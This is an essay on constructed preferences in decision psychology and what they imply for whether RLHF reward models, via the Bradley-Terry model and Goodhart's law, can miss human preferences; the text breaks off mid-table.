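# Constructed Preferences and Whether a Reward Model Can Miss Them

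## What preferences, elicitation and reward models are, and how the question arises

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee or one chatbot's answer above another's. Other people can't observe this ranking directly, so they have to ask about it. A researcher can offer a choice between two options, request a rating from 1 to 5, or ask the person to name a price. Each of these is an elicitation method. Since about 1970, psychologists have found that the answers shift with the method, and many have concluded that people often form a preference while answering instead of retrieving one from memory. They call such a preference a constructed preference.

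AI developers depend on such answers. They train reward models, which score the outputs of another AI system, on human judgments about which output is better. Critics say reward models miss what people want, a criticism that is easy to understand if people wanted something before anyone asked them, but much harder if they did not.

### One pair of options, two ways of asking

Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, asked people to value pairs of improvements, such as a computer upgrade and cleaner air, in two ways. People chose which improvement was more valuable to them, and they stated their willingness to pay, the highest price they would give for each. They tended to favor the air when choosing and the computer when pricing. In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of this research, Slovic reports that 41% of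 respondents chose the air but put the higher price on the computer. He presumes that people look for reasons when they choose, and that the reasons for clean air are nobler, whereas a better computer brings familiar prices to mind.

This result contradicts the classical theory of choice, which assumes procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent elicitation methods yield the same ranking. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a reprint of a 1988 paper, compare this assumption with weighing. To find the heavier of two stones, one can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance, or weigh each on a scale and compare the readings. The two methods agree because each stone has a weight and both methods respond to it. Choosing resembles the pan balance, pricing resembles the scale, and the classical theory assumes that each person has a definite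 order of preference that both reveal. Choosing and pricing disagree for four people in ten, so either one of the methods is biased or those people had no definite order of preference.

Slovic quotes Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler, who use a joke about three baseball umpires to describe what values might be. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, and values might likewise be something people report with some bias, like body temperature. The second calls them as they are, and people might simply know their values, as they know the multiplication table. The third insists that pitches are nothing until he calls them, and values might likewise form only when people report them. Slovic thinks the evidence favors this third view.

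### How developers train a reward model

Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the method into three parts: collecting human preferences, training a reward model on them, and training the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

A reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt. An annotator, often a paid worker, picks the better response in each pair. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The annotator picks a response that mentions Rayleigh scattering over one that says light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The reward model is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number for each response, and training adjusts it so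 that the chosen response gets a higher number than the rejected one. In the last stage, which involves no annotators, the language model being trained writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model toward responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Annotators often give more information than is used to train the reward model. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes early work on language models that used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", then reduced each answer to a binary choice for training. An even number of points also rules out a tie, so an annotator with no preference between two responses still has to pick one, and that choice looks like any other in the training data.

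To get from picks to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual pick. If the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the scores a little; if the annotator picks B, the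 loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap by a larger step. Now add a response C with a score of 0. People should choose B over C 73% of the time as well, and they should choose A over C 88% of the time. The formula leaves no freedom about that last figure once the other two are in place.

Taken literally, this formula is a theory of how annotators answer. Xing (2026) explains in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that it treats each answer as a noisy but direct measurement of a single hidden reward, so an even split between two responses means that they are about equally good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions a developer accepts by using the formula. Preferences must be transitive (whoever ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C), one number must capture everything that matters about a response, only differences between those numbers may affect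 the choice, and answers must be independent from pair to pair and unaffected by who is answering. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the core assumption, that there is a reward function $r^*$ from which people's choice probabilities follow.

The function $r^*$ takes a prompt and a response as inputs, but not the elicitation method, so using it also assumes procedure invariance, an assumption that gets less notice. A respondent who chose the air over the computer but priced the computer higher would need one function for choices and another for prices.

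Some of this can be tested. Xing proves that scores fitting a set of choice probabilities exactly exist if and only if the log odds (the logarithm of the probability of one choice divided by the probability of the other) sum to zero around every closed loop of options. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two language models, the sums differed from zero by more than sampling noise, so no assignment of scores can reproduce those votes. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and not a law of nature, which seems right. Even a perfect fit would show only that people choose as if they were consulting a score, which is compatible with their constructing preferences as they choose.

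### Goodhart's law and the objective it needs

Small errors in a reward model become large ones once a training algorithm goes looking for responses with high scores. The general name for this is Goodhart's law, the observation that optimizing a proxy (a measure that stands in for what one wants) tends to separate it from the goal it stood for. Write $U$ for the proxy and $V$ for the true objective. In the simplest case, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, treat as the most fundamental, the proxy is the objective plus noise:

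$$U = V + X$$

Selecting for high $U$ selects for high $V$ and also for values of $X$ that happen to be high. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero, an option with $U = 4$ has $V = 2$ on average. Its $V$ falls short of its $U$, but a higher $U$ still means a higher $V$ on average.

The more alarming pattern is that the objective $V$ starts to fall while the proxy $U$ keeps rising. *The reverse Goodhart problem* distinguishes this from the weaker claim that maximizing $U$ raises $V$ no more than maximizing $V$ itself would. The weaker claim is true by definition, but the claim that $V$ eventually declines is substantive and false for some pairs of proxy and objective.

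Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small example of the decline. The world contains amounts $x$ of happiness and $y$ of beauty, neither of which can be negative, and limited resources impose the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. True value is $x + y$, but beauty is hard to measure, so the optimizer maximizes $x$ alone. Whether maximizing this proxy does harm depends on the starting point. Starting from 3 units of each, the optimizer ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so total value falls from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from 2 units of each, it ends at the same place, but total value rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25.

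All of these statements mention $V$. The noise $X$ is $U - V$, so neither "noise" nor "true value has dropped" has a meaning without $V$. Charles Goodhart's own remark, made in 1975 about monetary policy, concerned statistical regularities that policymakers observe and then try to exploit, and all the quantities in an observed regularity are recorded. The version AI researchers use replaces one of those quantities with a goal. Manheim and Garrabrant define that goal as a function that assigns a number to every state of the world, and they assume that the person in charge has such a function but knows too little to act on it directly. For a reward model, the function would have to come from what people prefer.

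Neth shows that Goodhart's law can hold even if $V$ is not a full numerical function. An earlier condition for proxy failure, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, requires a utility function with meaningful distances between its values. Neth instead requires that something the proxy ignores is above its minimum today, and that driving it to the minimum would leave things worse than they are now. For this, states of the world only need to be ordered from worse to better, and the order may be incomplete. Neth also gives a weaker condition, under which maximizing the proxy fails to reach the best outcome. It requires only that some states be best, so a defender of Goodhart's law can give up most of $V$ but not all of it.

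### The argument that there is nothing to miss

Put the law next to the air and the computer, and an argument suggests itself.

1. A proxy misses a preference only if the preference exists independently of the proxy.
2. Many preferences do not exist before elicitation.
3. So for those preferences there is nothing to miss.

Premise 1 is the lesson about $V$ applied to a single ranking. Premise 2 has moved from psychology into AI research. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF assumes each person has a preference about a response and that the annotation task captures it. In many domains, they argue, no preference exists before the question is asked. In one dataset, they found an annotator who had rated the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 once and 54 another time. They think the annotator saw the answer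 as balanced one time and evasive the other. They expect annotators to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than the other, so premise 2 is about many preferences, not all.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because premise 1 requires independence from the proxy, while premise 2 denies that preferences exist before elicitation. A ranking that someone forms this afternoon in answer to a question is still that person's ranking, and a reward model trained last month on other people's answers can get it wrong. The conclusion follows only with the extra assumption that the proxy also produces whatever elicitation brings about. In a case that comes close, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes elicitation designed to make people's stated preferences fit the model of preference that the learning algorithm assumes, so the form of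 the answers depends on the form of the proxy. But the assumption still needs a defense as a general claim.

Six views of what a preference is respond to the argument in different places.

- The view that many preferences do not exist until people are asked supplies premise 2, and whoever holds it together with premise 1 has to accept the conclusion or find fault with the step to it.
- The view that preferences exist beforehand, and that every method measures them with error, rejects premise 2 and puts the disagreement between methods down to noise and bias.
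- The view that preferences are dispositions to choose also rejects premise 2, because a readiness to pick the air if asked is there before anyone asks, but it allows one person to have different dispositions for different methods.
- The view that preferences are the best interpretation of behavior qualifies premise 1, since the ranking that makes most sense of everything a person does can be independent of a reward model without being an item stored in the head.
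- The view that one way of asking has authority over the others rejects the step to the conclusion, because the answers of the right method count even if the person formed them on the spot.
- The view that inconsistent choices can guide judgments without true preferences can grant premise 2 and still reject the step, because a proxy can contradict the choices that a person makes consistently.

### Three standards for a miss

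A proxy misses when it ranks two options in the opposite order to some standard. Much of the dispute arises because people don't say which of the three standards in use they mean.

The same-method standard compares the reward model with the answers that the same elicitation method would have given. Developers apply it whenever they hold back some of the annotators' picks and count how many the reward model predicts. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of the same course that reward models are trained for accuracy on such picks. The standard doesn't depend on what people wanted beforehand, but a reward model can still fail it. Suppose that 100 people compare each pair among three responses, and that A beats B by 52 to 48, A beats C by 52 to 48, and B beats C by 62 to 38. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by total wins, so B, with 110 wins, scores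 above A, with 104, although a majority picked A over each of the others. Xing shows that such reversals can arise when annotators notice some differences more easily than others.

Under the privileged-method standard, answers from one elicitation method override those from the others, and the reward model misses when it contradicts them. Xing uses a standard of this type, the "deliberative reward", which is the evaluation a person would make after taking in all the relevant information, under the criterion intended by whoever commissioned the judgments. No one needs to have made that evaluation in advance. The standard does need a reason for picking the method, and the verdict depends on which method is picked. For example, a reward model trained on choices might score the air above the computer for one of the 41%. It has missed if prices are the privileged method, but not if choices are.

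The agreement standard counts a ranking only if all methods agree on it. Ghafouri and colleagues use a similar standard when they test whether an annotator answers consistently across equivalent wordings, orders and occasions, but they treat consistency as evidence of a genuine preference, while the agreement standard requires only agreement. The agreement standard leaves gaps in the ranking, much like the incomplete order that is enough for Neth's condition. If someone prefers the clear explanation of the blue sky in a choice, in a rating and in a price, a reward model that scores the mumbled one higher has missed that preference. For the 41%, the standard doesn't rank the air and the computer, so a reward model can rank that pair either way without missing a preference.

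## The view that many preferences do not exist until people are asked

People who hold this view accept that some preferences exist before anyone asks about them, such as a lifelong tea drinker's preference for tea. Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He argues that people have no "master list" of preferences to consult for these options. But the evidence that started this line of thought came from much simpler options, bets that can each be described in one line.

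### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to imagine playing pairs of bets such as this one:

- the safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- the long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94 per play. The students first picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they looked at the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it (their willingness to accept). Across six pairs, they chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they then asked a higher price for the long shot. When they had chosen the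 long shot, they asked a higher price for the safe bet only 6% of the time.

Indifference between the bets doesn't seem to explain the reversals. Participants had marked how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safe bet, their average rating was 3.10 if they later priced the other bet higher and 3.06 if they priced the safe bet higher.

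Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether the students could have had a single ranking and made random slips. Suppose the safe bet is the true favorite in a share $p$ of cases, and students sometimes slip when choosing and sometimes when pricing, with the same chance of a slip whichever bet they favor. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which both answers favor the safe bet and $d$ the share in which both favor the long shot. Let $b$ be the share in which students choose the safe bet and price the long shot higher, and $c$ the share with the opposite reversal. Then

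$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d) - (b+c)}$$

In this experiment $a$ was 0.085, $b$ was 0.425, $c$ was 0.031 and $d$ was 0.459, so $p(1-p)$ would have to be about 0.29, which is impossible because it can't exceed 0.25 for any share $p$. Two further experiments also gave impossible values. So random slips can't explain the reversals, however often people make them, although a systematic bias in one of the methods still could.

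In one of those further experiments, 14 students played for money on a roulette wheel and answered every question three times. When they chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time. In a transcript of one interview, Lichtenstein and Slovic list the answers of a student who chose the safer bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, priced the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550, and said he was satisfied with his prices and his choices. Choosing and pricing produced opposite rankings, but each produced the same ranking all three times, so he wasn't answering at random.

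Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward, usually by too little. A nearly certain $4 prize needs almost no adjustment, while the $16 prize must be reduced by about three-quarters. People choosing between the two bets have no such starting point, because they can compare the bets feature by feature.

The other experiment supports this account. It used 49 pairs and asked students how much they would pay for each bet. About half the time that students chose the safe bet, they offered more for the long shot. The more the possible loss on the long shot exceeded the loss on the safe bet, the more often students chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the losses had no comparable effect on prices. The ratio between the two prizes affected prices (0.55) but not choices (−0.03). If people used one ranking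 for both answers, a feature that changed the ranking should have affected both choices and prices.

### An attempt to discredit the result, and a diagnosis

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw what was at stake for their field and set out to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they drew up thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts that would make the reversals irrelevant to economic theory. One was that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have led participants to behave peculiarly. Grether and Plott offered special incentives, let people declare themselves indifferent, controlled for income and for the order of the tasks, and tested whether people were inflating their prices as a bargaining tactic. As Slovic recounts, the reversals survived all of it, to their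 surprise. (Later market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency did eliminate them.)

A result this stubborn still needs a diagnosis, because a reversal can arise in two ways. Call the safe bet $H$, for its high probability, and the long shot $L$, and write $C_H$ and $C_L$ for the prices a person puts on them. Someone who reverses prefers $H$ to $L$ but gives $L$ the higher price. If each price is worth exactly as much to that person as the bet, their preferences run in a circle:

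$$C_H \sim H \succ L \sim C_L \succ C_H$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sim$ means "is worth the same as". Either the circle is real and people have intransitive preferences, or a price is not worth the same as its bet and procedure invariance fails. The difference matters for the construction view because a person with circular preferences could still give the same answers under every method, whereas a failure of procedure invariance means that the answers depend on the method.

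Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two by adding a sum of money to each pair of bets. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. The experimenters also have that person choose between $5 and each bet. The four possible combinations of answers have different explanations:

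| $5 or the long shot (priced at $6)? | $5 or the safe bet (priced at $3.50)? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | The long shot is overpriced |
| Long shot | Safe bet | The safe bet is underpriced |
| $5 | Safe bet | Both |
| Long shot | $5 | Preferences run in a circle |

Participants reversed their preferences at the usual rate, between 40% and 50%. Only 10% of the reversals were circular, and in the other 90% procedure invariance had failed. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. Overpricing here means only that people ask for more than they would accept when choosing between the bet and the money. Tversky and his co-authors did not take overpricing to mean that choices reveal the true preference and prices distort it.

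They attribute the overpricing to compatibility between the question and the features of the options. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the prizes get more weight when people price a bet than when they choose between bets. A related study that Slovic describes replaced some of the cash prizes with others, such as a week's pass to the local movie theaters or a dinner for two. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, which supports the explanation but also suggests that it is incomplete. Reversals also occur without bets. When participants were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

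### How the response format changes the weights

Tversky and colleagues had proposed a more general theory two years earlier, in their 1988 paper on contingent weighting. They argued that people evaluate an option by weighing its attributes against each other, and that the weights depend on how people are asked to respond. Their best-known example concerns a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year and two programs to reduce them. Program X would cut deaths to 500 for $55 million, and Program Y would cut them to 570 for $12 million. Of those who chose between the two, 67% chose X.

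Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled in a value that would make the programs equally attractive. Psychologists call this task matching. Suppose the cost of X is missing and someone writes $40 million. That person considers X at $40 million as good as Y, so X at $55 million must be worse than Y. Each answer therefore implies a choice, and only 4% of the implied choices favored X.

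A simplified version of the theory shows what has to change between the tasks. Let $w_m$ be the amount a person would spend to save one life when answering by method $m$, and score each program as

$$V_m = w_m \times \text{lives saved} - \text{cost}$$

X saves 70 more lives than Y and costs $43 million more, so it scores higher only if $w_m$ is above about $614,000 ($43 million divided by 70). The person who wrote $40 million would accept an extra $28 million for those 70 lives, which makes $w_m$ $400,000. If the same person chooses X in the choice task, $w_m$ must be above $614,000 for that task. In both tasks the facts about the programs are the same, and lives saved count in a program's favor while spending counts against it, but the exchange rate between lives and money is different.

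Tversky and his co-authors argue that people making a choice tend to ask which option is better on the most important attribute, because that is easier than working out a trade-off and easier to defend afterwards. They can't do this when matching, which requires them to give a number. Slovic had seen the effect in 1975. He had people adjust pairs of options until the two were equal in value, then choose between them in a later session. People tended to choose the option that was better on the more important attribute, such as the baseball player with the higher batting average over the one with more home runs, although they should have split about evenly between options of equal value.

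### Query theory

Contingent weighting describes how the weights change but explains little about the mental process behind the change. In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed a mechanism called query theory to explain why people usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. The traditional explanation is that owning an object makes it more valuable to the owner.

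On their account, buyers and sellers ask themselves the same questions in a different order. A seller first looks for reasons to have the object and then for reasons not to, while a buyer does the reverse. People take up the questions one at a time and answer the first most fully, partly because their attention fades and partly because the reasons already in mind make opposing reasons harder to recall. The seller therefore thinks of more reasons to have the object than the buyer does, and names a higher price.

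To test this, the researchers asked people to list their thoughts as they settled on a price, and scored the order of those thoughts on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every thought in the object's favor came before every thought against it. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. People could have listed thoughts that justified a price they had already chosen, but the researchers also changed the order directly. When they told sellers to think first of the drawbacks and buyers to think first of the advantages, the gap between their prices shrank or disappeared.

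In query theory, people construct preferences by drawing heavily on reasons already in their memory. Asking them for a price determines the order in which those reasons come to mind, and therefore the balance between them.

### What was there before the question

This evidence counts most against one of the three umpires in Tversky and Thaler's joke, the one who calls pitches as they are. If people simply knew their values, they would give matching answers to equivalent questions. Their answers about bets and traffic programs don't match, which rules out this view in those cases. The view of the umpire who calls pitches as he sees them is harder to rule out, because biased reports of a real value can also differ, just as two faulty thermometers can give different readings of the same temperature.

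In a 1990 research report, Tversky called the dependence of choice on the elicitation method perhaps the major observation in favor of a constructive approach. But that dependence could also arise if people already had preferences and the methods measured them inaccurately. The better argument for construction is that choices and prices depend on different features of the bets, and that changing the order of people's thoughts changes their prices. Construction is the simpler account because it can explain these results without a finished ranking that people consult first and distort afterwards, but this doesn't prove that no such ranking exists.

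Even when people construct a preference in response to a question, they construct it from something they already have. In *Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff considers what that might be. At one extreme, people have a ready answer to almost any question about their values, and a researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other, they have a few basic values and must derive everything else when asked. Fischhoff describes a middle ground of stable but partial views, where people have thought through some aspects of an issue but haven't worked out what those imply for the question in front of them. A respondent to the traffic problem might be sure that lives matter more than convenience and that budgets are limited, without ever having settled on a price per life.

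A preference reversal between bets is also compatible with stored values. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) note that choices and selling prices should agree if prices reflect preferences and people use the same rule in both tasks to combine what the prizes are worth to them with the chances of winning. A reversal shows that at least one of these conditions fails. Perhaps only the rule differs between tasks, in which case a person's values for $4 and $16 would stay the same.

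The word "constructed" covers two claims, which Warren, McGraw and Van Boven separate in *Values and preferences* (2011). The first is that a preference changes across contexts. They contend that preferences are always constructed in this sense, because context influences nearly every part of judgment and choice. The second is that a person calculates the preference while judging or choosing. Many preferences are constructed in this sense, but to different degrees, depending on people's goals, mental limits and experience.

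A preference may have existed beforehand even if it changes with context or has to be calculated when someone asks. Someone who wants soup in January and ice cream in July has a preference that changes with context, but we could have written down both parts of it in March. Most people have to work out 17 times 24 when asked, but the answer was already 408. A person's values and the facts could likewise settle a preference before anyone has worked it out.

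The claim that no ranking existed before people were asked depends on three premises. People calculate the ranking when asked, the result depends on which of several equivalent methods they use, and nothing else about them makes one result the right one. Experiments support the first two premises for bets and traffic programs. The third is about what would make one answer the right one, and measuring how often rankings reverse between methods can't establish it. The view is therefore defensible only in a narrower form. For some pairs of options, people had values, reasons and habits of calculation before the question, but no ranking that held across methods.

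### What this implies for a reward model

If the narrower claim is right, annotators' picks are rankings formed while comparing two finished texts, not noisy readings of a hidden reward. A reward model trained on them predicts what that procedure produces. Suppose a developer trained two reward models to score traffic programs, one on choices and the other on matching answers. The first would probably score X above Y, and the second Y above X. On the construction view, neither model would have missed an earlier preference, because people had no ranking of this pair before they were asked. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, goes further and suggests that perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized", since people pursue many goals that have no common measure. If he is right, missing rankings are not limited to occasional pairs of options, and no complete numerical scale exists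 to serve as the true objective $V$ in Goodhart's law.

Even so, a reward model can mispredict people's later answers. The annotator is like the umpire in the baseball joke, whose call settles what the pitch was, and the reward model is more like a spectator guessing the call. Constructing a preference could at most make the person answering infallible, and only about their answer to that question at that moment.

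Contingent weighting also implies that only some rankings depend on how people are asked. Suppose a Program Z costs $55 million, like X, and leaves 570 deaths, like Y. Anyone who wants fewer deaths and lower costs will rank Y above Z, whatever exchange rate they use. Readers are unlikely to have considered this pair before, so their ranking is constructed in the sense that they calculate it on the spot, but a reward model that scores Z above Y still gets their preference wrong. Some pairs that involve a trade-off also have a ranking that stays the same across methods. If a person's $w_m$ is $400,000 when matching and $800,000 when choosing, their ranking of X and Y depends on the method, because the threshold of $614,000 lies between those values. Had X cost only $20 million more than Y, the threshold would have been about $286,000, and the person would have favored X under both methods.

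Even when people have no prior ranking of two options, critics can fault the way their preference was elicited. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued in 1993 that people who design surveys about the value of the environment should work "not as archaeologists" but as architects, who build a defensible expression of value rather than uncover an existing one. The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued similarly about informed consent that if a physician's description of the options helps to form the patient's preference, the physician should do this consciously and without dominating the patient. A developer who writes instructions for annotators has a comparable responsibility, and can be criticized for a hurried or slanted procedure.

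Critics can call this result a miss, though, only if they hold that answers from a better procedure override the ones the developer collected. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews after the roulette experiment give this idea some support. The experimenter pointed out the inconsistency to 11 of the 14 students, and six of them changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more changed an answer only after the experimenter showed them how someone could keep taking their points by selling them the long shot at their own price, swapping it for the safe bet they preferred, buying that back at their lower price, and starting again. Two refused to change anything and insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. Most of the students, then, came to treat at least one of their answers as a mistake. But the experimenter's comments grew more directive the longer a student held out,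 so the interview may have shaped the corrected answers as much as the response format shaped the original ones.

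## The view that preferences exist beforehand and are measured with error

Six of the roulette players changed an answer after a little persuasion, perhaps because they had noticed a mistake. That explanation fits the first umpire's view that people already had a ranking and each elicitation method measures it with some distortion.

Charles Plott, who with David Grether had tried to discredit preference reversals, became the best-known defender of this position. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* (1986), he acknowledged that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, and said economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. Ten years later he offered a reason why the theory might fail those tests and still be true of people.

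### Plott's discovered preferences

Plott (1996), in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, proposes the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that each person has coherent preferences but doesn't automatically know them or act on them. Instead, people "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection and practice" (quoted in Tufano, 2008, *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*).

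Plott describes three stages. In the first, people face an unfamiliar task. They try to get what they want, but they respond impulsively and shortsightedly, and their choices can look inconsistent or random. In the second, repetition, feedback and real incentives bring their choices into line with stable underlying preferences, and Plott calls these "considered choices". In the third, which concerns groups, people start to allow for the fact that others are choosing rationally too.

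On this account, the students who reversed their preferences between bets were still in the first stage. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, explain that, if so, such anomalies in surveys may be errors in what people state and would not count against the standard theory of preference. They also distinguish two things that practice can teach people: how the task works (for instance, that asking a high price won't make the experimenter pay more) and what their own tastes are.

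People can stop learning their own tastes early, even if Plott is right. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, mention that one of them avoided celeriac for years, expecting to dislike it, and enjoyed it when she finally tried it. To study such cases, they ran an online game in which 646 people spent a budget on bread and nine fictional fruits. The experimenters had assigned each fruit a value in points, but players saw only a rough guess of a fruit's value until they bought it. Players learned most of the values and then largely stopped experimenting, so their choices became stable while some fruits remained untried. They ended up too pessimistic about those fruits, because they bought the fruits they overrated and corrected the mistake, but never tried the ones they underrated. Stable choices are therefore weak evidence that someone has finished discovering their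 preferences.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to the hypothesis on other grounds in a 1996 comment, which Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*. Plott explains consistent choices by rationality and uses psychology only to explain the exceptions. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that explains illusions but takes accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue for distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on other days, so one theory should cover both. This is a good objection to Plott's use of separate explanations, but it doesn't refute his main claim, since a distance misjudged in fog is still a real distance. Whether practice leads people to stable preferences is a question for experiments, and Ferreira and Gravel call the evidence mixed in *Revealing preference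 discovery*.

### Simonson's inherent preferences

Plott's hypothesis mostly concerns preferences after practice. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued that a person's preferences can be largely in place before they first encounter an option. His position was surprising because he had produced some of the best-known demonstrations of constructed preference.

Simonson (2008), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that construction often plays an important part in choice, but thinks researchers have misread many of their own demonstrations. On this view, people find it hard to judge how good an attribute is in absolute terms, or how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another, so they rely on whatever comparison the task offers. If so, people's answers about the traffic programs could differ between choosing and matching even if their concern about deaths and spending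 stayed the same.

Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on Simonson's article, add that some famous context effects depend on preferences people already have. Suppose a shop sells a light laptop and a fast one, then adds a third that is slightly heavier than the light one and just as slow. More shoppers tend to choose the light laptop, because it is now clearly better than one of the alternatives. But the third laptop can have this effect only on shoppers who already want less weight. This is correct, but it doesn't fully support Simonson's case, because Slovic's and Fischhoff's doubts were about trade-offs, like the one between the light laptop and the fast one.

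Simonson also makes a bolder claim about things people have never tried. In *Regarding Inherent Preferences*, a reply to his commentators, he proposes that how much someone will like licorice, chili peppers or the Nintendo Wii (a game console with a motion-sensitive remote) is largely determined before they first try it. The setting can mask this disposition, and the disposition can change while dormant. It is not an attitude stored in memory, so Simonson's view does not depend on Slovic's "master list".

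James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne, who had helped develop the construction view, were not persuaded. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), their reply, calls the notion of an inherent preference unclear and argues that constructed preferences can be stable. Kivetz and colleagues, who were more sympathetic, say this could happen because someone who repeatedly meets the same context may construct the same preference each time. They would rather speak of dispositions toward general qualities such as sweetness, comfort or speed, which people turn into preferences for the particular products they encounter. They also admit that it is currently hard to test whether a choice came from an inherent preference. For example, Simonson had taken a sudden liking to a pillow, but something in the shop that he didn't notice might have caused it.

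This view seems strongest for licorice, because a first taste produces a reaction the taster didn't choose. A reader's response to a clear explanation of why the sky is blue may be similar. It is harder to say what the equivalent of a first taste would be for Program X, or for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

### What it would mean for a reward model to be wrong

Suppose people have preferences before anyone asks, and let $u(x)$ be the value a person places on option $x$. This is the hidden reward that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, and it can serve as the true objective $V$ in Goodhart's law. A reward model misses the person's preference when it scores $x$ above $y$ although $u(y) > u(x)$.

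On this view, a reward model can miss people's preferences in two ways. First, the developer may have collected too few picks for the model to predict what annotators would choose. Testing it on held-back picks will expose this. Second, the picks themselves may misrepresent what annotators prefer. If annotators in a hurry give too much credit to a confident tone, a reward model could predict every held-back pick correctly and still overrate confident answers. A language model trained to score well on it would then come to sound more confident than anyone wanted. Collecting more picks in the same way wouldn't reveal the problem.

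Economists who want policy to respect people's preferences face the same difficulty, and many try to remove the bias. Robert Sugden, a critic of this practice, calls it preference purification in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, borrowing the term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Purification requires knowing which part of an answer is preference and which is bias.

### Why the answers cannot separate preference from bias

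Let $v_m(x)$ be the value that a researcher observes for option $x$ under method $m$. The view amounts to this equation:

$$v_m(x) = u(x) + b_m(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $b_m(x)$ is the bias that method $m$ adds for option $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages to zero. Tversky and Simonson's 1993 model has a similar form, with a stable value plus a term for the other options on offer. Kivetz and colleagues warn that a good fit to the data doesn't show that people form preferences the way models of this kind describe.

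With enough answers, the noise disappears. The other two terms remain stuck together. Take any function $f$ of the options, add it to the preference, and subtract it from the bias of every method:

$$u'(x) = u(x) + f(x), \qquad b'_m(x) = b_m(x) - f(x)$$

Each sum $u'(x) + b'_m(x)$ equals the old sum $u(x) + b_m(x)$, so the two versions predict the same answers for every option under every method. But $u$ and $u'$ can rank the options in opposite orders.

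The cleaner air and the better computer make a small example. Suppose that someone has answered often enough for the noise to cancel, and that a researcher has put all the answers on one scale. When choosing, this person values the air at 6 and the computer at 4. When pricing, the values are 3 and 5. At least three accounts fit (each cell gives the air first, then the computer):

| Account | True values | Bias when choosing | Bias when pricing | Real preference |
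|---|---|---|---|---|
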